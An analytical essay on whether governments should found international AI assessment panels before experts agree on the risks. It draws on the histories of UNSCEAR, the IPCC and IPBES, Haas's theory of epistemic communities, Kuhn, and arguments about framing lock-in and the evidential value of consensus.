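# Should international AI institutions be built before scientists agree on the risks?

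## What a scientific panel does, and what it means to found one before consensus

An international assessment panel is a body of experts that reviews existing research on a problem for governments but does not make rules. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments have founded others for radiation, the ozone layer and biodiversity. In 2025 the United Nations founded one for artificial intelligence, while experts still disagreed, often sharply, about how dangerous the technology is.

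Some people think governments should found a panel before scientists agree, because the panel helps them reach agreement. Others think an early panel defines the problem and how to measure it too soon, and that governments then have to keep those definitions and measures after the evidence has changed. The AI panel is too new to show which view is right, but older panels have long records to compare.

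Three of those records matter most, those of the scientific panels on ozone, climate and biodiversity. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) convened a Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer in 1977, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, set up their own assessment panels in 1989. UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to produce assessments that the IPCC calls "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) dates from 2012. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel) in August 2025. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's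 task as an annual report on the risks, opportunities and impacts of AI.

### Assessment, kept apart from rules

Skodvin's *Origin and Design* takes its definition of an assessment from the historical work of Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues. In an assessment, experts review what their field knows about a specific question, judge how good the evidence is (which a bibliography does not do), and offer findings relevant to solving the problem.

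Radiation shows how a scientific panel differs from research, regulation and treaties, because by the 1960s the field had all four. A long study of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with money from the US Atomic Energy Commission, was research that produced new data. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, acts more like a regulator and has what it calls "a formal mandate for establishing safety standards". The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bound its signatories to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The scientific panel was the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which read the studies and told governments what they showed as a whole.

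UNSCEAR came before the agency and the treaty. By the mid-1950s hydrogen bomb tests were spreading radioactive fallout around the world, and governments wanted to know what it was doing to people. The General Assembly created UNSCEAR without a vote on 3 December 1955 (UN record, *Effects of atomic radiation*, 1955). A few days earlier, a British minister had told Parliament that the committee's job would be to "receive, collate, evaluate and publish" information on radiation levels and their effects on people and the environment (Hansard, 1955).

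Some proposals were broader. In March 1955 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed a UN commission that would also establish an agreed danger threshold for radiation and recommend how to stay below it. At the UN, the Soviet Union wanted the committee to work on protection and medical treatment as well. Britain objected that the World Health Organization and the International Labour Office were already doing that, according to the minutes of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955). The narrower mandate was adopted. The UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* (2006) still described it as covering only levels and effects, with protection and the benefits of radiation technology left to other bodies.

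Velasco and colleagues think this separation is why UNSCEAR has kept its scientific authority for nearly seven decades, and they recommend it to later panels. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's office for digital technologies, so this is partly the UN's view of itself. In *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation*, the historians Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager (2025) quote a former head of the IAEA praising UNSCEAR's reports as impartial and dispassionate, and call the praise hyperbolic. In their account, geopolitical and industrial interests shaped the whole process of judging radiation risk, usually with little or no input from the people exposed.

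An American telegram from 1958 partly bears them out. In the US State Department's *Telegram 1310 From USUN*, sent shortly before UNSCEAR published its first report, the US mission to the UN warned Washington that people would read the report's conclusion as a call to suspend nuclear tests on health grounds. It also passed on the department's view that the Belgian wording of that conclusion was the best obtainable in the committee, so governments were bargaining over the text. The mission conceded that few of the facts were new and that many came from a report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but it worried that UN publication would give them "world-wide attention and sanction".

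An assessment panel can give facts that specialists already know an authority that governments find hard to ignore, even without the power to make rules. The UN Information Service credits UNSCEAR's reports of 1958 and 1962 with providing the scientific basis for the nuclear test ban. That claim comes from an anniversary press release, and a treaty among nuclear powers surely had other causes too.

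### Four things "consensus" can mean

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among the relevant experts on a stated claim. It may fall well short of proof. Skodvin explains that panels look for consensus because it signals which knowledge is settled enough to act on, and because visible disagreement can weaken public trust and give governments a reason to delay.

The trouble is that people often leave out the stated claim. When somebody objects that there is no consensus yet, the missing agreement could be any of these:

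1. that a hazard is possible;
2. that harm has already occurred and somebody has observed it;
3. how large the harm is, or will be;
4. what to do about it.

Experts can reach one of these and still be far from the next. Velasco and colleagues give the example of genetically modified crops. After decades of studies, experts agreed that approved crops posed no greater health risk than conventional ones, but people went on disagreeing about what to do, now over ethics, economics and governance.

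The case of fallout in the 1950s shows how a panel can be founded after scientists agree on one question but before they agree on another. Scientists did not seriously doubt that radiation could do harm. Hermann Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations, and experts from three countries concluded at a 1949 conference in Chalk River, Canada, that any level of exposure might carry some risk. Harm from high doses had also been observed in survivors of the atomic bombs and in the "radium girls", factory workers who developed jaw necrosis and bone cancer after painting watch dials with radioactive paint and shaping the brushes with their lips. Lindee and colleagues describe both cases.

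Agreement went no further for the small doses that fallout delivered to everyone. In November 1955, Australia's delegate said that doctors and geneticists did not agree on the levels at which radiation might produce genetic effects, and gave this as the reason to set up a study (minutes of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 777th Meeting*, 1955). Two days later, Britain's delegate, Sir Pierson Dixon, was more cautious for the same reason. India wanted the committee to evaluate collectively the reports it received. Dixon opposed this because it was extraordinarily difficult to get a consensus even "among the geneticists of a single country", and he thought the first task was to establish the facts. Both governments wanted the committee but differed over how much agreement to ask of it.

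Two years of work by the committee did not close the gap. The draft report that the US mission saw in 1958 put the possible toll of continued testing, on its most unfavourable assumptions, at 2,000 to 30,000 cases of leukaemia a year and 1,000 to 120,000 major genetic defects, a 120-fold range. According to the N.Z. Press Association's summary that August, *Stopping A-Tests Would Benefit Health*, the committee warned in its published report that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic damage, and that a slow rise in radiation might harm large populations before anyone could trace the harm to it. The committee added that its estimate might equally be too high.

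The members openly disagreed about what to do. They rejected a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate end to tests by ten votes to three, with two abstentions. The committee did write that ending contamination from tests would "act to the benefit of human health", but added that decisions about controlling radiation were outside its scope.

The UN founded UNSCEAR after scientists had agreed that radiation was hazardous, but before they agreed on how much harm fallout was doing or what governments should do about it. The claim that a panel was founded "before consensus", whether on radiation or AI, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what experts had not yet agreed on.

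### Who the members are, and who approves the words

The members of an intergovernmental panel are states, which nominate the experts and approve the key texts. An expert-only panel is made up of individual scientists, whose texts don't need government approval. Skodvin points out that when states nominate the experts, scientific merit is not necessarily the main criterion.

UNSCEAR falls between the two. Its members are states, but each sends scientists to do the work. Brazil's delegate argued in 1955 for appointing countries instead of individuals, because a country could contribute all its resources, while even an outstanding scientist could contribute only so much. Britain and the United States wanted a compact group of eleven. Twenty delegations, led by the Latin Americans, asked for a better geographical spread, and the membership rose to fifteen (listed in the minutes of the UN General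 Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955)). It is now 31, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment.

The IPCC is a fully intergovernmental panel, a design that Skodvin describes as novel and risky when governments chose it. The design gives politicians a direct way to influence the work, which can damage the panel's scientific authority, but it also gives scientists a direct channel to governments. IPBES copied this design. The UN AI Panel is made up only of experts, which Velasco and colleagues welcome because they think its members can diagnose the situation while staying out of policymaking.

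The IPCC's rules of procedure (IPCC, 2018) distinguish three levels of government endorsement. "Approval" means that governments have discussed and agreed a text line by line, and it applies to the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most readers see. "Adoption" goes section by section and applies to the longer part of the Synthesis Report. "Acceptance" applies to the underlying chapters, which governments endorse as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating the sentences. After acceptance, the authors may still change the chapters to make them consistent with the approved summary (IPCC, 2024), so the negotiated text can have some effect on the scientific one.

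The approval session is also the last chance to shape the text that ministers' speeches and negotiations will draw on, as Hughes (2024) observes in *The Politics of Approval*. In March 2023, delegations from 195 countries spent a week going through the summary of the IPCC's latest Synthesis Report. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, large emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, weakened its message. Such a session produces a consensus of governments, in the sense that none of them still objects. Velasco and colleagues value this consensus for the political commitment it brings, and see the slowness and softened wording as the trade-off. It is different from agreement among scientists, which a panel may have long before the session opens.

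### Framing and lock-in

Framing is the choice of what the problem is, which terms and measures describe it, and whose expertise counts. This choice can look like a technicality. In 1955 the Soviet Union wanted the UN to treat radiation from bomb tests separately from radiation from peaceful uses. Dixon saw no justification for separating them, since both could cause mutations. Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate, answered that bomb tests and peaceful uses were as different as a hurricane and a fan.

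Britain's framing prevailed, and UNSCEAR assessed natural, medical, industrial and military radiation together. The US mission noted in 1958 that the health hazards of bomb tests were statistically only a fraction of those from medical and natural sources, though it expected the many harmful effects described in the report to weigh far more with the public. But India's delegate had argued in 1955 that what mattered was the increase over the level to which human beings had adapted, and in 1958 India asked the committee to declare that tests were at present the main source of the rise in worldwide contamination. Five members voted for this, five voted against, and five abstained. The American and Indian statements could both be true of the same measurements, but a government that read only the American one would probably have worried less.

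Lock-in occurs when an early framing persists even after the evidence has shifted, because changing it would be too disruptive. A change might break the continuity of a series of measurements, for example, or conflict with the terms used in a treaty. Persistence alone does not prove lock-in, though. UNSCEAR has treated radiation from all sources as one subject for seventy years, most likely because Dixon had the biology right. To show lock-in, a critic has to find evidence that supported a different framing and show that the panel, or the governments that relied on it, kept the old one to avoid the disruption of changing it.

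### The question, and a harder one beside it

The question is whether governments should found an assessment panel once experts agree that a hazard is possible, but before they agree on how large it is or what to do about it. The case for founding one early is that a panel helps experts and governments agree sooner, while the case for waiting is that early framings of the problem persist after the evidence stops supporting them. Historical evidence can support or weaken both claims. If both are true, the choice depends on which effect is larger and on whether a better-designed panel can make early framings less persistent.

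The discussion so far concerns panels that assess risks. Founding a body that sets or enforces rules before consensus is harder, because a regulator has to pick a number, while a panel can publish a wide range. Early radiation experts assumed that exposure below some threshold did no harm, and they based the dose standard on the reddening of white skin under external rays, which was no guide to the harm from radium that a worker had swallowed. In 1936 the US National Bureau of Standards published a "tolerance dose" of 0.1 roentgen a day, and the figure stood for twelve years, through the building of the atomic bomb. By 1946 the American standards committee had begun to write "permissible dose" instead, which Lindee and colleagues read as a quiet admission that no level was certifiably safe. Poland's delegate told the UN in 1955 that Polish research put the tolerable maximum at 0.01 roentgen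 a day, a tenth of the 1936 figure. An assessment panel could have published both numbers and explained why they differed, but the people who ran the bomb plants had to work to one of them, and that limit determined how much radiation their workers could be exposed to.

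## The case for founding a panel early

People who want governments to found a panel early generally accept that the science is unsettled, and see that as the reason to found one. Governments have to make decisions about AI whether or not the evidence is conclusive. Advocates expect a panel to give governments better evidence, and more agreement about it, than they would otherwise have.

### The evidence dilemma

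At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to support an international report on the safety of advanced AI. Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). They often held back from confident views because a scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged", and they left it to policymakers to judge how much caution the ambiguous risks deserved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work. In the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the experts named the policymakers' problem the "evidence dilemma". In steps, it goes like this:

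1. AI capabilities sometimes advance quickly and unexpectedly.
2. Evidence about the risks of a new capability takes time to gather.
3. Governments therefore often have to weigh benefits and risks without much evidence.
4. If they act anyway, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary.
5. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities may leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the harm.

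The report had this problem itself. Work on it ended on 5 December 2024, and before it came out in January, OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than any earlier model's. On one test of abstract reasoning, o3 performed at a level that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note telling readers to keep these results in mind when reading the risk assessments.

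*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the dilemma at length. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) restates it differently. In the 2025 version, an early measure might prove useless, and a government could presumably drop it. The 2026 version raises the worry about lock-in, saying that acting too early can "lead to entrenching ineffective interventions".

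By July 2026 the UN AI Panel had also made a version of this argument. It warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In UN News's (2026) version, the technology may have moved on by the time there is enough data. That is arguably worse, because the evidence would describe last year's systems and waiting longer wouldn't help.

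All these versions are about rules and safeguards, so the dilemma does not by itself settle whether governments should found a panel. Advocates of an early panel think it would soften the dilemma. A panel restricts nobody, so founding one on weak evidence does little harm if the risk turns out to be small, and it may bring strong evidence sooner. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar argument about national regulation. It argues that regulators should first help people to identify, study and deliberate about AI risks. It also warns that calls for more evidence have served as a delaying tactic before, over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

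Bengio mentions that companies and governments can also reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance which safeguards they will introduce if evidence of a given risk appears. Someone people trust then has to judge whether the evidence has appeared, and a standing panel could do that.

### The proposal for a Commission on Frontier AI

A few months before the Bletchley summit, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, compared four kinds of international body that governments might want. One would set standards, another would widen access to AI, and a third would carry out safety research. The fourth, a Commission on Frontier AI, would be an intergovernmental panel modelled on the IPCC, IPBES and the ozone panel. It would assess, for example, how regulation affects innovation, who benefits from AI, and which capabilities could be dangerous if misused.

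The eleven authors included university researchers and people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of them, Bengio, now co-chairs the UN AI Panel, so some of the case for an early panel comes from someone who went on to help run one.

Ho and colleagues argue that waiting may not bring agreement. Experts already disagreed in 2023 about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Ho and colleagues thought such disagreements might get worse as AI's effects grew in scale and number. They offer little evidence for this prediction. The example of genetically modified crops supports it only partly at best, because experts did come to agree on the health risks, though people still disagreed about policy. Still, if the prediction holds for AI, a government that waits for consensus could find it further away each year.

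They also think some risks may require international action before they materialise. Governments need at least a rough shared picture of where the technology is heading to act that early, and in 2023 none was widely accepted.

An early panel would have had little research to review. By comparison, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Commission could make up for the thin literature by holding workshops and publishing research agendas. It could also write a conceptual framework, as IPBES did, with a shared set of terms and relations into which researchers could fit existing and later studies. Ho and colleagues had doubts about whether all this would work, but thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances.

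### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas offered a theory of how experts come to influence international policy. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

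- values that give them a reason to act;
- beliefs about what causes the problem;
- standards for what counts as valid knowledge;
- a common policy project.

This combination sets epistemic communities apart from other groups. In the dispute over whaling, the scientists who studied whales were an epistemic community, but the managers of the whaling industry and the environmental campaigners were not. Haas would expect the scientists to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermined their beliefs about causes, but would expect an interest group to continue.

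The theory has three parts: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. After a shock or crisis, officials may not know which policy is in their interest, so they ask experts. The experts explain causes and likely consequences, which narrows the range of policies officials consider. Some experts then gain positions in ministries and international secretariats. From there, their view spreads to other countries and can outlast the crisis.

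This helps the case for an early panel, but less than it might seem. Haas explains why governments that don't know what they want would listen to scientists, and why it helps to give the scientists a permanent place. But Haas also makes agreed knowledge part of the definition of an epistemic community. Its members argue, sometimes intensely, and reach a new consensus when new information comes in, but they start from shared beliefs about causes. Haas observes that when experts split into camps, politics tends to settle the matter. Experts are split on AI, and some contributors to the 2025 safety report thought the large-scale risks were decades away while others thought they could arrive within a few years. An early panel would have to produce the agreement that Haas takes as given.

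Agreement among experts also doesn't always lead governments to cooperate. In the case of international commodity agreements, experts came to agree that countries would not gain jointly by cooperating, and the effort collapsed. Haas also says that experts can agree on something false. A panel could bring early agreement on a mistake, and under the theory, that would still count as influence.

To test for influence, Haas recommends tracing what the experts believed and did, and which plausible policies governments dropped as a result. He also recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they weren't, before and after the experts got involved. This is slow work, and few people seem to have done it. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on the theory still looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one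 case at a time.

### How a panel might bring agreement sooner

The case for an early panel combines four mechanisms. Each could exist without the others, and each should have left different evidence in the histories of the older panels.

The simplest benefit of an early panel is a common language. AI researchers might need one because some of their terms have more than one meaning. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for risks from the widespread deployment of AI across society, such as job losses. In the EU's AI Act it refers to risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. Two experts using different definitions could argue about how high the systemic risk is without actually disagreeing. A panel can choose one meaning, and can also show how separate pieces of work fit together. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) liked this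 about the IPCC, where independent groups build the models and one body compares and synthesises the results.

If a panel's vocabulary helps, researchers should adopt it in their own papers, and some disputes should end when people notice that they meant different things. A vocabulary that appears only in the panel's own reports has helped little. The panel also deserves little of the credit if the fields were already converging on the same terms.

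A panel can also show where research is missing and draw scientists to it. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a late 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that consensus could be as simple as agreeing on what nobody knows yet. The contributors to the 2025 safety report disagreed about much, but they reported broad consensus among researchers on which questions needed work, such as how to measure progress in AI reliably and what level of risk should trigger safeguards. The 2026 edition lists evidence gaps in each section. Such a list gives scientists a reason to study the gaps and funders a reason to pay for the work.

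With AI, though, interest from scientists may not be enough, because companies hold much of the evidence. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that industry produced 51 notable models in 2023 and academia 15. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022. Academics can't study what companies won't disclose. A panel backed by governments might get companies to disclose more, but not if it only reviewed published work.

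If this mechanism works, research should increase more on the gaps a panel has named than on similar topics it hasn't named. A general rise in research would be weak evidence, since a problem that worries governments enough to found a panel will attract scientists anyway.

A panel can also build trust. Officials and scientists who have worked on a report know how its authors reached their conclusions, and should find it harder to dismiss them as somebody else's opinion. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, thought this mattered especially for developing countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports a recommendation by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis that the UN's AI panel involve policymakers, much as the IPCC does. They also wanted the panel to cover AI's benefits along with its risks, so that as many states as possible would take an interest.

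Trust is the hardest of the four to test. Governments that take part in a panel may accept its findings sooner than those that stay out, but perhaps they joined because they already believed them. Better evidence would be a sceptical government that joined and then changed its position after its own scientists had worked on the report.

The last mechanism is timing. Politicians pay attention to a problem in bursts, often after a crisis, and a crisis leaves little time to choose experts and review the literature. The OECD post calls time the biggest challenge. It notes that the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish its first report, whereas some people in the AI industry were predicting human-level AI within three years. Most of the IPCC's delay came before the panel existed, and founding a panel early would cut that part. The UN AI Panel released a preliminary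 report less than a year after its creation, and the UN (2026) expects its first comprehensive one in 2027.

UNSCEAR's first two reports came out before the test ban treaty, which is consistent with this mechanism. But a report can be available and still go unused. If the mechanism worked, the records of a negotiation should show delegates using the panel's findings when they drafted the terms. If they relied on national studies, or on a group of experts convened for the negotiation, it made little difference that a panel already existed.

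### Could research networks do it without a panel?

Scientists already have conferences, journals and joint projects, and these may be enough. Haas gives this view some support, since he holds that epistemic communities need no formal meetings and that their ideas can spread across borders through these channels. He also cites Diana Crane's study of international scientific groups, which found that scientists' shared beliefs mattered more to the outcome than the organisations they worked through. If that is right, governments could fund research without founding a panel.

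*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes pilot projects at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, that borrow from the IPCC's process. Researchers at a conference could plausibly agree on terms and publish a list of open questions. But as the paper acknowledges, little in AI research has depended on consensus. Researchers build their careers on new results, so someone who spends a year reconciling other people's definitions will probably get less credit than someone who publishes a new method. A request from governments gives researchers a reason to do this duller work.

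Research networks look weaker on trust and timing, because both depend on officials, and most officials don't attend machine-learning conferences. Haas thinks that whether governments apply agreed knowledge depends on whether experts can gain and use power inside the bureaucracy. A research network can do this through members who hold government posts, but it cannot count on having such members in every country that matters.

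The International AI Safety Report is one option between a conference and a full intergovernmental panel. Its experts published an interim version six months after the Bletchley summit. Governments nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the text. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford have proposed combining a slower UN process to build agreement among governments with a smaller group to report quickly on extreme risks. If such a group can do most of what an intergovernmental panel would do, the case for the panel is weaker, but governments would still have a reason to organise some kind of assessment early.

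The order of events in the older cases should help distinguish what panels did from what networks of scientists did. If scientists had largely agreed through their own meetings and journals before governments founded a panel, the panel at most conveyed that agreement to governments. Advocates of early founding need cases where scientists were still divided when the panel began, and where participants then moved toward agreement faster than other scientists.

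## The case for waiting

Sceptics argue that an early panel could do harm even if it restricts nobody. A panel has to define the problem before it can assess anything. If it does so while scientists still know little, governments and researchers may have to work with that definition for decades.

### How an early framing sticks

Lock-in is easiest to see in technology. Stirling (2010), in *Keep It Complex*, mentions the QWERTY keyboard and the light-water nuclear reactor, which crowded out possible alternatives. He thinks research priorities can lock in too, and he has both studied scientific advisory committees and served on them. He doesn't explain how an assessment panel might cause this, but it could happen in five steps:

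1. The founders divide the problem into categories, since a panel needs chapters and working groups.
2. The panel recruits authors to fit the categories. A question that falls between two chapters has nobody to argue for it.
3. Research money follows. Funders pay for work on the gaps the panel has named, so evidence piles up inside the original categories, and they come to look better supported than any alternative.
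4. Negotiators copy the panel's terms into treaties, and ministries and companies start collecting data to match.
5. Later evidence favours different categories, but a change now needs the consent of everyone who has built on the old ones. In a treaty or an intergovernmental panel, that can mean every member state.

Advocates of an early panel count the extra research as a benefit, and it is one if the panel has picked the right gaps.

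Suppose a panel founded in 2023 had judged how dangerous an AI system might be by the cost of the computing used to train it, and a treaty had then required special checks on any system above $100 million. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. By 2025 a developer could have trained an equally capable system for $10 million, and by 2027 for $1 million, without the special checks. Scientists would have seen the problem early. But a country whose developers benefited from the exemption would have had a reason to block a new measure, and could have done so simply by withholding its consent.

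In this example, the panel's bad measure did little harm until negotiators put it in a treaty. A panel can presumably change its terms in its next report if they haven't been written into law, though this would lose some continuity. The danger of lock-in should therefore be greatest when a treaty follows soon after the panel. That is awkward for advocates, because early influence on a treaty is one of the benefits they hope for.

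### Why a young field is more exposed

The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote the best-known account of young sciences in *The Route to Normal Science* (1962), a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. He argues that a field matures when its members adopt a paradigm, an achievement so impressive that they model later work on it. Before that, rival schools compete, and researchers have no agreed way to tell which facts matter, so they mostly collect the ones that are easy to collect.

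Kuhn's example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when nearly every leading experimenter had a different theory. One early group took attraction to be the basic effect, explained repulsion away as a kind of mechanical bounce, and put off studying conduction for as long as possible. Almost none of the early catalogues of electrical effects include the fact that chaff jumps to a rubbed glass rod and then flies off again, though this turned out to be an important clue.

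An AI panel may miss important evidence if it relies on the test results that companies happen to publish. If governments had founded a panel on electricity around 1735, it would probably have covered attraction but not repulsion. Even careful reviewers could have missed that clue, because hardly anyone had written about it.

Velasco and colleagues also draw on Kuhn, describing a first stage of "pre-science" with many competing theories and no agreed ground rules. They say that scientists have not yet agreed on what AI really is or what impact it can have, and warn that policies made without that foundation may be torn down and rebuilt. They see this as a reason to set up panels, but a sceptic can use it to argue for waiting, since a panel's categories would lack the same foundation.

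Kuhn gives the sceptic one good argument. In his histories, disputes between scientific schools usually ended when one school produced something the others could not match, not through negotiation. Benjamin Franklin did this by explaining the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. If AI research works the same way, a panel can do little to speed up agreement, and whatever it writes before such an achievement may soon look dated.

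But most of what Kuhn says does not favour waiting. Experimenters built the Leyden jar in the 1740s, while the rival schools still disagreed, working from a theory that failed to explain many known effects. Velasco and colleagues credit Kuhn with the view that innovations can take root only once scientists agree, which is hard to reconcile with this example. Kuhn also quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion". A shared framing that is wrong may at least lead people to run the experiments that reveal the error.

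A paradigm could also take a very long time to emerge. Kuhn calls the road to a firm consensus extraordinarily arduous, and he left open which parts of social science, if any, had reached one. Much of what an AI panel would assess, such as the effect on jobs, is social science. Kuhn also claims that journals and professional societies tend to follow a field's first paradigm, but he exempts medicine and technology, which exist to meet a social need. An assessment panel also exists to meet a social need, so it is hard to see why it would have to wait for a paradigm.

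A mature field can still have a narrow view of its subject. In *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* (1962), Kuhn says that a paradigm can insulate scientists from socially important problems that they cannot state in its terms. A panel founded after scientists reach consensus might overlook the same problems they do.

Ho and colleagues give a better reason to worry about a young field. They note in a footnote that if their proposed commission followed the IPCC model, states would nominate the experts without a "robust climate science discipline to buffer against political interests". If a government nominates a climate scientist with eccentric views, other climate scientists can point to textbooks, standard datasets and a long record of tested predictions. But where experts on AI risk disagree, a government can pick a well-qualified one whose opinion suits it, and nobody can easily show that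 the choice was political.

A mature discipline also makes a report's summary harder to distort. Under the IPCC's procedure, any amendment to the summary must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. If the experts cited in that report disagree about whether a danger is a few years or decades away, almost any wording is consistent with it. Ho and colleagues concede that a commission may fail to build scientific consensus, especially if it aims for broad political representation.

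### Why agreement inside a panel may be weak evidence

Even if an early panel agrees, a government will still find it hard to decide how much to trust the panel. Suppose the government wants to know whether a claim about AI is true, and starts out thinking it 50% likely. Each expert gives the right answer 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. Each independent yes then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each independent no divides them by 1.5. Ten independent yeses multiply the odds by 1.5^10, or about 58.

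If the ten experts meet together, the first to speak might say yes and the other nine might go along out of deference or tiredness. The government would again hear ten yeses, but it would have learned only what one expert thinks.

| What the government hears | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One expert says yes | 60% |
| Ten experts, asked separately, all say yes | 98% |
| Ten experts, asked separately, split seven to three in favour | 84% |
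| Ten experts on a panel all say yes, nine of them following the first | 60% |

The government can learn more from ten independent experts who disagree than from ten who agree because they followed a leader. It should also be a little suspicious of unanimity, because ten independent experts of this quality would all give the same answer on only about one question in 160.

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a large majority is often better evidence than complete agreement, because a few dissenters are a sign that members of the group made up their own minds. In one well-known survey, 97.1% of the climate science abstracts that took a position on human-caused warming endorsed it. Dellsén thinks 100% would plausibly have been weaker evidence, other things being equal. Experts don't always judge independently. Early in the twentieth century, several French physicists reported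 observing "N-rays", a kind of radiation that does not exist, presumably because René Blondlot, who had announced the discovery, was so eminent. Dellsén's argument applies only where experts could plausibly be wrong, as they surely could be about the risks of AI, though not about the shape of the Earth.

A report that a panel adopts by consensus cannot send this signal. Beatty points out in *Consensus* that the IPCC counts it as consensus when nobody openly objects, so readers cannot tell how far the members agree. In an earlier paper, quoted in the blog post *Masking Expert Disagreement*, he suggests that committees may also hide their disagreements to protect their status as experts.

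The example of the ten experts leaves out one advantage of panels, which is that members can share evidence and correct each other's mistakes. If a government polled ten independent experts like these and followed the majority, tossing a coin for ties, it would be right about 73% of the time. A panel would do better than the poll if discussion made its single answer right more often than that, which seems quite possible when the members hold different pieces of the evidence. The philosopher Boaz Miller writes in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* that some psychological studies find that critical discussion brings groups closer to the truth, while others find that it drives them to extremes.

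The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that anyone should aim for consensus at all. *Consensus in Science* (Solomon 2001) argues that science has often progressed without it. In later work, which Miller summarises, she studied conferences at which the US National Institutes of Health had experts write consensus statements on disputed medical questions. She found that a conference was useful only when there was enough evidence but people had not yet seen what it showed. The institutes usually held them either too early, when the evidence was insufficient, or too late, when it was already clear and a statement was redundant.

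This is a serious problem for an early panel that wants to deliver a verdict, but less so for one that reports how wide the disagreement is, as UNSCEAR did in 1958 by publishing a range of estimates. According to Miller, Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel also object that such meetings can answer questions between science and policy, which researchers wouldn't normally take up on their own.

Stirling argues that committees should publish their differences and the assumptions behind each view. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, a mature field. Many reported little or no uncertainty, yet together they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee explains why its members' recommendations differ and still sets a rate, which shows that publishing differences can work. When Stirling and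 colleagues mapped the views of different science advisers on genetically modified crops, civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use", but the minister, Mo Mowlam, liked them.

John Beatty and Alfred Moore make a related proposal that members be free to dissent from the conclusion, as long as the whole community agrees that the deliberation was adequate. Miller isn't sure how realistic this is. In any case, both remedies suit an early panel at least as well as a late one, because there is more disagreement to publish early.

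One worry about deliberation is that founding a panel while rival ideas are still weak could lead scientists to abandon a good one, because a panel speeds up communication. Miller describes computer models by Kevin Zollman in which scientific communities face a trade-off between communicating quickly and communicating reliably. If researchers hear too soon that most of their colleagues have given up on an idea, they may drop it too, and if the idea was right, the community never finds out. Miller cautions that such models apply to real cases only if their assumptions hold there.

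### Whether a consensus body can keep up with AI

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that representative international bodies that work by consensus are "ill-suited to keep up with rapidly-changing technologies". It doesn't compare cases to support this, but older panels have been slow. Velasco and colleagues put the traditional assessment cycle at five to seven years, and say General Assembly processes can take years to address a new issue. The UN AI Panel is meant to avoid such delays by reporting every year.

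Slowness alone is a weak reason to wait, because a body that needs several years to get going will be ready even later if it is founded later. The objection is stronger when combined with lock-in, since a panel could publish a report every year and still use the same chapter headings for twenty years.

### Waiting, or starting with something looser

Waiting in the strict sense means founding no international panel until experts largely agree on how large the risks are. But governments that wait let whichever legislature or agency moves first frame the problem and choose the categories. Velasco and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already sort AI by level or type of risk.

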